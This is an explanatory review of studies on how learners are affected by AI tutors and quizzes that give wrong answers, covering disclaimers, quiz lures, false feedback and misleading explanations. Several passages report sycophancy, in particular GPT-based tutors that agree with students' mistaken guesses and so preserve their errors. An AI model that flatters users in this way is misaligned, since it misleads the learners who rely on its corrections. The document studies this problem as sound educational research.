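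The researchers studied what children think makes a chatbot trustworthy, not how many errors they would catch. Each child could set how confident their chatbot sounded, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The average setting was 2.7 for elementary school chatbots, 2.6 for middle school and 2.3 for high school. No elementary school chatbot had the lowest setting. The workshops covered AI hallucinations, and the middle and high school students said afterwards that they understood them better, but several still gave their chatbots the highest confidence setting. The age groups attended different kinds of workshop, so age may not explain the difference in settings.

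Some children instead judged a chatbot's trustworthiness by whether it did what it was meant to do. Of 34 chatbots that middle schoolers built for fun, ten had instructions to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One child who had built a chatbot to be wrong and another to be right called both "pretty trustworthy" on that basis. This idea of trust is sensible for a toy, but it would be a bad guide to a homework helper, which can follow its instructions and still be mistaken about fractions.

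At least one middle schooler understood that a chatbot's confidence can mislead people. The student turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on the chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, and set confidence to medium on the school chatbot so that it would accept corrections.

Another child had noticed the false replies and added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information. The child thought this had "helped a lot", because the words "double check the information" appeared in the chatbot's reasoning. But clearer instructions turned the hidden errors off, and the rule may have worked simply by making the instructions clearer. Outside the workshop, a chatbot may write that it is double-checking and still get the answer wrong, so the child may have learned to trust the phrase too much.

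### Notices that the AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a notice in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*. In autumn 2025, 252 seventh-grade students at a school in Tokyo practised algebra with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. A randomly chosen group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The rest saw only a reminder to read his messages carefully. Each message appeared three times.

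The warned students asked for more hints per problem step (1.09 against 0.75), but their error rate and time per step did not differ reliably from the other group's. Nagashima and colleagues think the warning may have made students more reflective. But the extra hints came from Maddox, the source they had been told to doubt, so the warning could equally have made them less sure of themselves.

The experiment also can't show whether a notice helps students catch errors, because all of Maddox's hints were correct. People had written them in advance, without a language model. The researchers did not report test scores, because cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test.

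In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 computer science students in Canada answered a hard question about databases alone, then revised their answers with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. The researchers hadn't planned for the tutor to give bad advice, but it often did. They suspect this was partly because it tended to agree with students, who asked things like whether option C was correct.

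On average, students lost 0.10 of a mark out of 1 by revising, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. They took wrong advice on particular questions even though, at the start, they had rated their general trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7, below the middle of the scale.

For about half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its accuracy. These students lost 0.05 of a mark, against 0.14 for the others. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), and both groups still scored lower than before they asked for help. Bo and colleagues recommend such reminders as an easy measure, but warn that the effect may wear off as students get used to them.

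Students' comments suggest that another reason they don't check is that they don't see it as their job. Several said they trusted the tutor because their instructor had approved it. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes it led to in exams or assignments would count against the tutor "and not on me". That is understandable when a course provides the tool, but students who think this way will probably read a disclaimer as a formality.

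### Shorter and less certain answers

Li's team then tested two changes to the chatbot itself in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), again using a quasi-experiment with people studying a science or maths topic. One change made the chatbot's replies shorter, on the theory that long replies overload learners. The other made it express uncertainty in words every time it answered.

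Shorter replies helped people detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, probably because a student can find a bad inference by reading closely, and there is less to read. She would have to look up a false fact such as "Many of the leaders of the Khmer Rouge were educated in the Soviet Union", because the sentence contains no contradiction. Shorter replies did not lead people to consult other resources more.

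The chatbot that always sounded unsure made people less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. One problem is that when a chatbot hedges every answer, a student has no clue which ones to doubt, so she may ignore good advice along with the bad. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible. They also found that students who stop relying on a chatbot need something to keep them working at the material, because distrust alone doesn't send them to the textbook.

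## How wrong options on a quiz are learned as facts

A quiz requires a student to choose an answer, whereas she can read a summary without committing herself to any of its claims. If she chooses a false option and doesn't find out, she has practised giving a wrong answer.

Suppose the history student's quiz asks where many leaders of the Khmer Rouge studied, and offers France, the Soviet Union, India and Japan. She doesn't know, but she remembers that the Khmer Rouge were communists, so she guesses the Soviet Union. The quiz never shows her the answers. A week later an exam asks the same question without options, and "the Soviet Union" comes to mind. By then she may have forgotten that it was a guess.

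Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in a review of research on the testing effect, attribute the learning of wrong quiz options to the effect itself, which can strengthen a wrong answer as well as a right one. This also happens on tests that don't list options. People who wrongly recall something on one test are quite likely to do so again on the next, so a student who guesses wrong on a short-answer question may learn the guess.

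A student's reasons for choosing a wrong option seem to matter too. In their 2007 review, Marsh and colleagues concluded that lures apparently persist because of faulty reasoning, not because students have become familiar with them. The history student can go through her argument for the Soviet Union again in the exam, but she probably won't come back to "Japan", which she read but had no argument for. If this is right, the most dangerous lures are the ones that fit what a student half knows.

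### Reading a lure and choosing it

Reading a false option can do some harm even if the student doesn't choose it. Roediger and Karpicke describe a 1989 experiment in which Toppino and Brochin gave students a true/false test and later asked them to judge false statements. The students rated those from the test as truer than similar ones they hadn't seen, and later work found the same for wrong options on multiple-choice tests. In experiments from 1988 and 1990, students who had seen misspelled words were also more likely to misspell them afterwards. Jacoby and Hollingshead, who ran the 1990 experiment, remarked that marking may make teachers' spelling worse.

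Choosing a wrong option seems to do more harm than just reading it. The best quantitative evidence is indirect because it concerns correct answers. It comes from *Multiple-choice tests stabilize access to marginal knowledge* (Cantor, Eslick and colleagues, 2014). In its first experiment, 36 students at Duke University tried to answer general-knowledge questions, saw half of the questions again with five options each, and then answered the questions without options. Nobody told them which answers were right. When students had failed a question at first, they almost never gave the correct answer at the end (about 1% of the time) unless they had chosen it from the five options, so reading it among the options was not enough.

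That figure is for the option the researchers had designated as the answer, and they didn't report the same breakdown for lures. But it would be odd if people forgot the true options they didn't choose and remembered the false ones.

Students often don't repeat a wrong option they chose on a quiz when they are tested later. Half of the questions in this experiment were about things that don't exist, such as the process by which a live organism's hair turns white. All five options were invented, and the researchers had picked one (here "pigmosis") as the answer. Students chose it 24% of the time, close to chance, so they chose one of the other four about three quarters of the time. On a test straight afterwards they gave one of those four on 25% of the questions, and ten minutes later on 14%.

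### Passages, options and a warning not to guess

Roediger and Marsh's 2005 experiment shows how much a quiz both teaches and misleads the same people. Students read 18 short nonfiction passages on subjects such as geography, animals and famous people, then took a multiple-choice test on those passages and 18 others they hadn't read. Each question had two, four or six options, one of them correct.

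Finally the students answered the same questions without options, mixed with questions that the first test had left out. The instructions told them not to guess and to give only answers they were sure of. Roediger and Karpicke give the results:

| Options on the first test | Right answer, passage read | Lure, passage read | Right answer, passage not read | Lure, passage not read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
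| Not on the first test | 40% | 4% | 16% | 6% |
| Two | 67% | 6% | 34% | 9% |
| Four | 61% | 8% | 28% | 13% |
| Six | 61% | 9% | 26% | 15% |

The top row gives the baseline rates. Every version of the quiz raised the number of right answers, including the six-option version on passages nobody had read. Every version also raised the number of lures, which increased with the number of options.

The balance between right and wrong answers learned from a quiz depends heavily on preparation. When students had read a passage, a two-option question raised right answers by 27 percentage points and answers that repeated a wrong option by 2 points. When they hadn't read the passage, a harder, six-option question raised right answers by 10 points and repeated wrong options by 9, so they learned nearly as many false answers as true ones.

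Roediger and Karpicke think the experiment underestimates the problem in schools, where exams rarely penalise guessing. They are probably right about the number of wrong answers, but some of the extra ones would be guesses that students don't believe. The experiment also provides little evidence about how long the lures last, which no one had tested at the time. The later paper *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests* reports that the benefits and harms had both shrunk after a week but not disappeared.

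### Why extra options usually do harm

Each extra option gives the student another false answer to read and makes a wrong choice more likely. A student who guesses every answer will be wrong on 50% of two-option questions, 75% of four-option questions and 83% of six-option questions. A student who knows 95 answers out of 100 and guesses the other five will make two or three mistakes with two options and about four with six. Extra options hardly affect her score and may make her think harder about the answers she knows.

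This would explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether extra lures (wrong options) help or harm later memory. In *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, Butler, Marsh and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments and found both patterns. When people studied lists of unrelated words, more lures on the first test led to better recall later. When they studied facts from prose passages, more lures led to clearly worse cued recall and slightly worse free recall, in which people write down whatever they remember without any questions to prompt them.

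Butler and colleagues concluded that the effect of extra wrong options depends critically on the score on the first test. Extra wrong options improved later memory when people got nearly everything right, but damaged it when they scored lower. Students learning a textbook chapter are usually in the lower-scoring group.

WashU's *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018) recommends neither too many nor too few plausible options, and a test easy enough for about 80% of students to pass, because wrong answers may strengthen their memory for misinformation. A teacher can aim for this difficulty because she knows her class. A student who asks a chatbot for "a really hard quiz" on a chapter she has barely read is asking for the conditions that did the most harm in these experiments.

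### The same questions for strong and weak students

Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger (2009) repeated the test with real exam questions in *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*. They gave undergraduates and high school students old SAT II multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, American history and world history, and later asked about the same facts in cued recall. In all three experiments, students answered more questions correctly if they had seen them on the multiple-choice test. In some of the results, they also gave more of that test's wrong options as answers.

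Results varied widely around these averages. Students who scored well on the first test gained from taking it. Undergraduates who scored badly gained less, and high school students who scored badly ended up worse off. They did worse than the unprepared students in the 2005 study, who still gave more right answers than they would have without the first test.

High and low scorers can differ in ways other than what they know, such as how they approach a question they can't answer. But the result fits the experiment on passages, where the same people gained less and picked up more lures when they hadn't read the text. Quizzes seem to work well for practising material a student has mostly learned but poorly for introducing a new subject, at least when the student isn't given the answers.

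### False statements before and after reading

True/false questions raise the same problem in a simpler form, because roughly half the statements are false and the student sees no alternative beside them. Remmers and Remmers coined the term "negative suggestion effect" in a 1926 paper on true/false tests, but they didn't find the effect in their own data (James and Storm, 2025, *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*). Another researcher found it a few years later.

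James and Storm tested whether the timing of the test matters. In their first experiment, 128 undergraduates read a passage about Joan of Arc and one about Machu Picchu. They took a true/false test on one passage before reading it (a *pretest*) and on the other after reading it (a *posttest*). A false statement might be that Joan took a vow of silence, when in the passage it was a vow of chastity. After five minutes of Sudoku, the students filled in the blank in "Joan of Arc took a vow of ___". The researchers counted every answer of "silence", whether or not the student had seen the false version. The baseline was the rate of that answer among students whose test had left out that fact.

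Two further experiments, each with 140 students, added feedback. The feedback in one showed only whether each statement was true or false, while the feedback in the other also gave the correct fact. All three experiments measured memory within minutes.

| Feedback on each statement | Intrusions after a posttest | Intrusions after a pretest | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 13% | 3% |
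| "True" or "false" | 15% | 8% | 2–3% |
| "True" or "false", with the correct fact | 4% | 2% | 2% |

False statements came back more often when students took the test after reading the passage than before. This is surprising if the harm comes from choosing false statements, because students chose fewer of them when they had just read the passage. A wrong choice seems to do more harm after study than before it.

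Part of the reason must be that after a pretest, a student reads the passage, which contains the truth, whereas after a posttest the false statement may be the last thing she reads on the subject. James and Storm doubt that this is the full explanation, because the posttest still produced slightly more intrusions when the feedback ended with the correct fact. That difference is tiny, though, and the third experiment alone is weak evidence for it. The evidence for the overall difference between posttests and pretests is much stronger.

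James and Storm prefer an explanation based on how people approach the two tests. On a pretest, students know they are guessing, so they treat the statements with suspicion. On a test after reading, they search their memory of the passage and may build the false statement into it. Students also have reason to distrust anything they remember from a pretest, since they hadn't yet read the material. James and Storm didn't test these ideas directly.

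A student who has an AI tutor quiz her the night before an exam is like the posttest group. Taking the quiz first and then reading the textbook would probably be safer, although these experiments didn't use AI-generated questions. That order would help much less if she then read an AI summary with the same mistake instead of the textbook.

### What quizzes do well

James and Storm also found that taking the test had a benefit. Without feedback, students later gave the right answer for 65% of the facts they had seen as true statements, compared with 46% of the facts left out of the test. Seeing a false statement did not lower average recall of the true fact, which was 50%, because the false statements reminded some students of the truth while misleading others.

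Quizzes can also bring back knowledge that a student has but can't reach. Someone may fail to recall who wrote *The Call of the Wild* but recognise "Jack London" at once. Cantor and colleagues used invented questions to study this *marginal knowledge*. A student can't have half-forgotten an answer that never existed, so any effect a quiz has on the real questions but not the invented ones must come from knowledge she already had.

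Within ten minutes of the quiz, and without any feedback, students correctly answered 46% to 52% of the real questions they had failed at first, compared with 2% or 3% of those that hadn't been on the quiz. In an online experiment, the figures after a week were 40% with the quiz and 16% without.

In the first experiment, the quiz raised the rate at which students answered real questions with lures by 21 points immediately and by 11 points ten minutes later. In the online experiment, the increase on real questions had disappeared after a week. Cantor and colleagues therefore saw no need to add feedback merely to stop students learning lures when a quiz is meant to bring back old knowledge.

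Their conclusion is reasonable for a revision quiz on things students once learned, but it doesn't carry over well to new material, where the quiz taught almost nothing without feedback. Students gave the designated answers to invented questions no more than 7% of the time at any delay, because they had no earlier memory of those answers to recall.

Strong lures can also be useful. *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges* reports two experiments in which well-written options led people to recall why the wrong ones were wrong. In the Khmer Rouge question, a student might reject the Soviet Union by remembering that it was Ho Chi Minh of Vietnam who studied in Moscow, and so practise a fact that the question didn't ask about. *On the learning benefits of confidence-weighted testing* reports that not everyone does this, and suggests that asking people how confident they are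 in the options may encourage it.

The benefits of multiple-choice quizzes aren't guaranteed either. In an experiment in a university course, *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* found that short-answer practice beat restudying when students could recall the material, but multiple-choice practice did not. *Supporting comprehension*, a 2025 paper, found in one experiment that multiple-choice practice did beat rereading a text, but true/false practice did not. The suggested reason is that a student who sees several options knows that only one can be right and can compare them, whereas a single statement gives her nothing to compare it with.

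Nearly every group in these experiments learned more correct than false information from quizzes with correct answers. The main exception was the weaker high school students.

### When the marked answer is wrong

Except for Cantor and colleagues' invented questions, the quizzes in these experiments had correct answers, but the answer key to an AI-generated quiz may be wrong.

Lures, the plausible wrong options on a quiz, are a modest problem if the answer key is right. Language models write convincing lures for much the same reason that their own mistakes are plausible, and students will sometimes choose them, but a chatbot can give the right answer a second later. *Learning from the Test* (Marsh and Cantor, 2014) reviewed possible remedies for learning from lures, including changes to their number and plausibility, and concluded that the best is to tell students the correct answers after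 the test. *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (Butler and Roediger, 2008) had tested this remedy. With a correct key, an AI quiz may well be safer than a paper test that a teacher returns with only a mark.

A wrong key turns this remedy into the source of the error. If the key gives "the Soviet Union" as the answer to the Khmer Rouge question, what a student learns from it no longer depends on avoiding the lure:

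| The student picks | If the key says France | If the key says the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| France | It confirms what she knows | It tells her that she is wrong |
| The Soviet Union | It corrects her | It confirms her mistake |
| Japan | She learns the right answer | She learns a false one |

In the lure experiments, students who chose a wrong option were most at risk of learning it as fact. If the answer key is wrong, students who choose the right option are also at risk, as is anyone who guesses and then reads the answer carefully. This is an inference from the quiz's design, because none of the lure experiments marked a false answer as right when a true one was available.

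The nearest thing to a test of it is hidden in Cantor and colleagues' second experiment. There, 48 students answered the real and invented questions with five options, and on half of the questions they then saw "the answer" for five seconds. For an invented question, that answer was false by construction, so these students had in effect used a wrong key on a subject they knew nothing about. Adding together every invented answer that the students later gave, whether it was the one on the key or another option, produces these figures:

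| What students saw for an invented question | False answers immediately afterwards | False answers two days later |
|---|---|---|
| A quiz question, then a false answer marked as right | 45% | 14% |
| A quiz question with no feedback | 17% | 9% |
| No quiz question | 2% | 1% |

Marking a false answer as right more than doubled the number of false answers people gave immediately afterward. Two days later the gap was only five points, and the researchers didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance. In the online experiment, people who read the invented answers once, for six seconds each, could give 33% of them immediately but only 5% a week later.

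A real AI quiz may have a worse effect. Familiar names such as "the Soviet Union" are easier to remember than invented words such as "pigmosis", and a student may take the same quiz on several evenings. However, students in the experiment had no true answer to compare with the false one, and real students often do.

How much that protects her depends on whether she trusts her own answer or the key. In *Memory and truth*, people who had answered correctly and then read false feedback still gave the right answer 99% of the time at the end, but the researchers had told them which answers were right and which were wrong. A student with a faulty AI quiz isn't told this, and the only correction she sees is wrong.

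## What happens when the feedback itself is wrong

The closest laboratory work to a quiz with a wrong answer key is the set of five experiments in *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019). In earlier research on the hypercorrection effect, students always saw the true answer after a mistake. Metcalfe and Eich sometimes showed a false answer, whether the student had been right or wrong.

Each student answered 64 general-knowledge questions (128 in the fourth experiment) and rated her confidence in each answer with a slider. After each rating, the computer showed a word in red for two seconds, either the true answer or a plausible false one, and she had to learn it. After the last question, she went through them all twice more, first to type the red word she had seen with each and then to type the true answer.

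In Experiments 3 and 4, students received no feedback on which red words were false. In Experiment 5, the computer immediately marked the false words and showed the true answers. The table shows the share of questions students answered correctly in the last round.

| First answer | Red word | Experiment 3 (24 students, not told) | Experiment 4 (40 students, not told) | Experiment 5 (24 students, told) |
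|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Right | False | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| Wrong | True | 56% | 42% | 63% |
| Wrong | False | 2% | 3% | 55% |

In Experiment 3, false feedback led students to give up about 30 of every 100 answers they had got right earlier in the same session, mostly ones they hadn't been sure of. The size of this loss is uncertain because students differed a great deal from one another and many had few right answers to lose. The loss in Experiment 4 was much smaller, at 8 points, and it's unclear why.

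These students didn't know the answers to begin with, and the false red words didn't help them find them, so they might have scored not much above 2% even without feedback. The experiments had no group without feedback to test this. Metcalfe and Eich also counted true answers in the last round but not intrusions, so the 2% can't be used to tell how many students now believed the red word and how many went back to their own mistake. The students did miss a lot, since true feedback would have taught them the answer to about half of these questions.

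After a mistake, though, the students remembered false corrections about as well as true ones. They recalled 62% of the false ones and 65% of the true ones in Experiment 3, and 54% and 53% in Experiment 4.

### Why false answers attach to confident mistakes

Metcalfe and Eich also tested whether a student's confidence in her first answer affected how well she remembered the red word. They took pairs of questions in which she had remembered one red word and forgotten the other, and checked which of the two first answers she had been surer of. If she had been surer of her first answer to the question with the remembered word in 63 of 100 pairs, and to the other question in 37, the score (a *gamma correlation*) is 0.63 minus 0.37, or 0.26. A score of zero means confidence made no difference.

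When students made a mistake and then saw a true red word, the scores were 0.26 in Experiment 3 and 0.32 in Experiment 4, which is ordinary hypercorrection. When they made a mistake and saw a false red word, the scores were 0.40 and 0.12, and the second rises to 0.21 without the few cases where the false word happened to be the student's own wrong answer. So students also remembered false corrections better when they had been sure of the mistake. When they answered correctly and saw a false red word, the score was close to zero in Experiment 3 and −0.17 in Experiment 4, where the surer a student was of the right answer, the less likely she was to remember the false word.

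Metcalfe and Eich explain the pattern with a question about the largest American state east of the Mississippi River. The expected answer is Georgia. Suppose a student answers Georgia and sees "Texas" in red as the correction. She rejects it because she knows that Texas is west of the river. Another student confidently answers Minnesota, which shows that she doesn't know where the river runs. When she sees "Texas", she realises that she may have been wrong. She accepts the correction because she knows that Texas is huge and knows nothing that counts against it.

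The same thing could happen with the question about where many Khmer Rouge leaders studied. A student who remembers reading about Pol Pot's years in Paris has a reason to reject an answer key that gives the Soviet Union, but a student who was sure the answer was China, because China backed the Khmer Rouge, does not. She may even find the key convincing, since it rightly marks her answer wrong and fits what she knows about communists and Moscow.

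Another possible explanation is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know fairly well, so they can connect a new answer to more of what they already know. This can't be the whole explanation, because people would then also remember false corrections better after confident right answers, and they didn't.

### Doubt about the true feedback

Experiment 5 reversed nearly all the damage from false feedback. Students who had been right almost always kept their answer after a false red word, even though they could still recall that word for 56% of the questions. They remembered the error without believing it. Students who had been wrong scored 55%, compared with 63% for those whose red word had been true from the start. The gap may come from the effort of learning a false answer as well as the true one.

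The labels also helped when the feedback had been true from the start. Students who made a mistake and then saw the true answer gave it in the last round 63% of the time in Experiment 5, but only 47% of the time in Experiments 3 and 4 combined. In Experiment 3, they could recall 65% of these true red words but gave only 56% as the true answer, so some students apparently remembered a correct answer but didn't trust it.

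A student who knows that her AI tutor is sometimes wrong but can't tell when may learn less from its correct feedback. Counting the tutor's mistakes wouldn't measure this effect. The evidence comes from comparing separate small experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

All five experiments used Columbia students, between 24 and 40 at a time, and each took place in a single session. Unusually for a classroom, students had to memorise the red word whether they believed it or not and then practise recalling it, which probably strengthened their memory of false answers. But the instructions told students that the red word might differ from their own answer, and an AI tutor that writes "Not quite, the answer is Texas" puts much more pressure on a student to change her mind. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how well students remember false feedback than about how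 readily they accept it from a tutor.

### Mistakes that the tutor confirms

The false answers Metcalfe and Eich gave students nearly always contradicted the students' own answers. AI tutors also praise wrong answers, and then the student has no disagreement to notice.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied what happens when a program marks right answers wrong or wrong answers right. Students in a beginners' programming course at the University of Illinois read short pieces of Python code and described in plain English what they did, and the program marked each description right or wrong. It was a simple statistical model, not a language model, and was about 87% accurate, roughly the same as the course's teaching assistants. For the study, the researchers set it to mark two of the practice questions right and two wrong whatever the student wrote.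 Later in the same session, students answered slightly altered versions of all the questions without feedback.

Some students did this in an online survey. Others did it in a video interview, where they also had to talk through what they thought of their answers.

| Practice answer | Mark it received | Right on the altered question, survey (36 students) | Right on the altered question, interview (29 students) |
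|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 32% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 28% |
| Right | Right | 77% | 78% |
| Right | Wrong | 32% | 73% |

These are raw figures, and the students weren't assigned to give right or wrong answers, so Li, Hsu and colleagues used statistical models to allow for differences between students and between questions. They still found that marking a wrong answer right harmed learning. Marking a right answer wrong did reliable harm only in the survey, where it happened just 19 times.

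Even when the program marked a wrong answer as right, it showed the student sample correct answers and usually a diagram explaining the code. Yet survey students reported the mistake in only 2 of 52 such cases, though about half of them said later that they hadn't reported every mistake they noticed. They typically spent 7 seconds on the feedback when a wrong answer had been approved, and 14 seconds when a right answer had been rejected. Students who are told they are right have little reason to read on, and Li, Hsu and colleagues think these students were also reluctant to admit that they had been wrong.

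Students who did better in the course were less likely to notice false praise, and their scores fell further because of it, possibly because they were more confident in their wrong answers.

False rejection caused a different kind of harm. On the later question, several of the students it harmed had reworded a good description until it was too vague to count as correct. They had stopped trusting a sound description rather than learned a false fact. The interviews may have prevented this by making students explain themselves before they moved on.

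Chatbot feedback can also be wrong because of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on beginners. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. For one program, students used a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to go along with the students' ideas. For the other, they used a chatbot without that instruction, which usually corrected them. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

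Students with the correcting chatbot closed 49% of the performance gap between the broken program and a repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot they closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They relied on the two chatbots equally often, but with the agreeable one they spent more of that time following bad leads, many of which they had suggested themselves.

Bo and colleagues also had the students rate 12 statements about the program, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using each chatbot. The correcting chatbot moved their mistaken beliefs towards the truth, while the agreeable chatbot left them about where they were. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ reliably between the two, so the gain was mostly in how firmly students held the correct ones. Neither chatbot had much effect on beliefs that were correct from the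 start.

So the agreeable chatbot mainly preserved mistakes students already had. This is less alarming than teaching new errors, but false agreement wastes the chance to correct a mistake when a student asks for help. Repeated agreement might also make the mistake harder to correct later, though a session of about 15 minutes is too short to test this.

Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and on average they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. One student who had done worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed the quality of their own questions. Another said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". One student rejected a sound correction from the less agreeable chatbot and afterwards rated that chatbot as unreliable.

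The gap between the chatbots is probably wider than it would be in ordinary use. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to state their own guesses first, which gives a sycophantic model something to agree with, and they gave both chatbots a list of each student's likely misconceptions. The 49% and 5% are also rough figures, because the study had only 24 students and their results varied greatly.

### False explanations

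The feedback in Metcalfe and Eich's experiments came without explanations. An AI tutor normally explains its answers, and a plausible explanation may make a false answer harder to resist.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 students who had finished their basic courses but hadn't begun their main hospital placements. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A third had no help, a third had correct AI-generated explanations, and a third had misleading ones that the researchers had designed to be plausible. These often drew a wrong conclusion from accurate premises.

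According to Matthew Solan's news report *Study* (2026), students got 21% of the questions right without help, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. The option supported by the misleading explanation made up 70% of the wrong answers in the misleading group, compared with 25% in the group without help. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives the share of all questions on which students chose that option, which was roughly 64% with misleading explanations and about 20% without help. The difference is comparable to the rise above baseline in the flashcard example.

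When the explanations were most persuasive, 82% of students chose the false answer, compared with 18% without help. When the explanations were less persuasive, 42% chose it, compared with 23% without help.

Both kinds of explanation also made students more confident. On a three-point scale, average confidence was 1.42 without help, 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who read correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. They therefore couldn't use their confidence to decide which answers to look up.

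Teng and colleagues' conclusion that the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit of correct ones seems too strong. The students scored 21% without help, about what guessing gives on five-option questions, so they had almost no knowledge with which to resist false explanations. It's also strange that correct explanations barely helped. Students who would follow a false explanation to a wrong option should have followed a correct one to the right option just as readily, unless the two kinds of explanation also differed in some other way, such as how clearly they pointed to one answer.

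More evidence would help settle this, but a study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 did find a benefit from correct AI explanations. Family doctors and people with no medical training judged pictures of skin lesions with various kinds of AI help (DHInsights, 2026). Among the people without training, correct explanations raised accuracy by about 13% and wrong ones lowered it by about 21%, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation, and people with more clinical experience resisted bad advice better.

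In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial on the medical students' trial, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that supervision may matter too. They contrast the trial with a year-long study of 372 senior students who used AI tools on hospital placements under experienced doctors. In that study, students who used AI more later reported greater understanding of AI, which in turn was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But those scores came from the students' own survey answers, so they don't show that a supervised student would have spotted one of the false explanations in the trial.

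None of these experiments tested what people remembered afterwards. The trial with medical students measured how readily beginners accept a false explanation, which is a step toward an entrenched error.

### When every piece of feedback was wrong

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback that was always wrong was better than no feedback, contrary to what this evidence suggests. The study randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on twelve maths problems in a tutoring program. One group got accurate AI-generated feedback, one got feedback with errors in half of the cases, one got feedback with errors in every case, and one got no feedback.

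The group whose feedback was always right and the group whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly between the initial and final tests, and by more than the group with no feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time didn't show a significant advantage. Learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion than those without feedback.

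Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Some of their data fit this explanation. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners judged it to be, and learners with more prior knowledge were better at spotting bad feedback. But if the gains came from catching mistakes, prior knowledge should have affected how much learners gained, and it didn't. The researchers also didn't assign learners to spend more time or to be suspicious, so the study can't show that either caused the improvement.

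The test is another reason for caution. Each lesson used the same two questions before and after the practice. The learners without feedback also answered the same questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain why other groups did better. But a gain could come from working out a few particular problems, and a learner who solved those two questions the second time might still hold a false idea from the feedback that would show up on a different question. Six questions in all is also a coarse measure for comparing four groups of about 60 people, and the odd pattern of gains at 0% and 100% but not at 50% could partly be chance.

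Steinbach and colleagues' abstract also contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, learners whose feedback was always wrong rated it more useful than the other groups did. According to another, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. Both can't be right, so neither should be used as evidence about whether students like bad feedback.

The result has a precedent in research on *erroneous worked examples*, in which students study a faulty solution and correct it. Nagashima and colleagues cite this research, along with Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, to argue that errors aren't harmful in themselves and that their effect depends on how learners engage with them. But students in that research are asked to find the mistake, while an AI tutor presents its errors as help, so a student may never learn that there was a mistake.

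The type of error also matters, and Steinbach and colleagues call for research that distinguishes between types. Faulty feedback might, for example, contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. A learner could then copy the answer or work backwards from it to find the wrong step. If the final answer were wrong, she would have nothing to check against. An error that doesn't affect the method, such as a wrong word in a sentence of encouragement, would hardly matter.

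### Why the experiments disagree

This result differs most from that of the statistics chatbot experiment, in which people who encountered errors did far worse on practice problems than people who encountered none. The experiments compared different things, which explains part of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Learners with errors compared with | What the score measured | Learners with errors did |
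|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics chatbot | Users of a chatbot without errors | Practice problems, with the chatbot at hand | Much worse |
| Teng and colleagues | Students without explanations | Exam questions, with the explanation available | Much worse |
| Bo and colleagues | The same students with a correcting chatbot | A repair task, with the chatbot at hand | Much worse |
| Li, Hsu and colleagues | Students marked correctly | Altered questions, without feedback | Worse |
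| Metcalfe and Eich | Students given true answers | Memory for the true answers | Worse |
| Steinbach and colleagues | Learners without feedback | The same questions as at the start | Better |

Bad maths feedback could be better than no feedback and still much worse than accurate feedback. It might at least make a learner look at the problem again, whereas a learner who got none may have moved straight on. The choice of comparison can't account for everything, because Teng and colleagues also compared students with a group that got no help, and found harm.

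Students also had the faulty source in front of them during some tests but not others. They had it in the statistics, medical and repair experiments, so the large losses there combine the effects of following bad advice and learning something false. Steinbach and colleagues' final test comes closer to measuring learning, but it was easy because the questions weren't new.

How easy the errors were to notice probably matters more than either of these. Learners whose tutor was wrong every time rated the feedback as inaccurate and found it confusing, and learners who distrust feedback may go back and do the problem themselves. Participants in the statistics experiment, by contrast, reported few of the errors they met. The maths feedback that was wrong half the time may have had too many errors to be much help and too few for learners to stop trusting it. Metcalfe and Eich's students, who also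 couldn't tell which feedback was true, learned less even from the true answers.

If this is right, harm may fall less than the error rate does as AI tutors improve. But this extrapolates from the extremes, because none of these experiments included a tutor that is wrong only 5% of the time.

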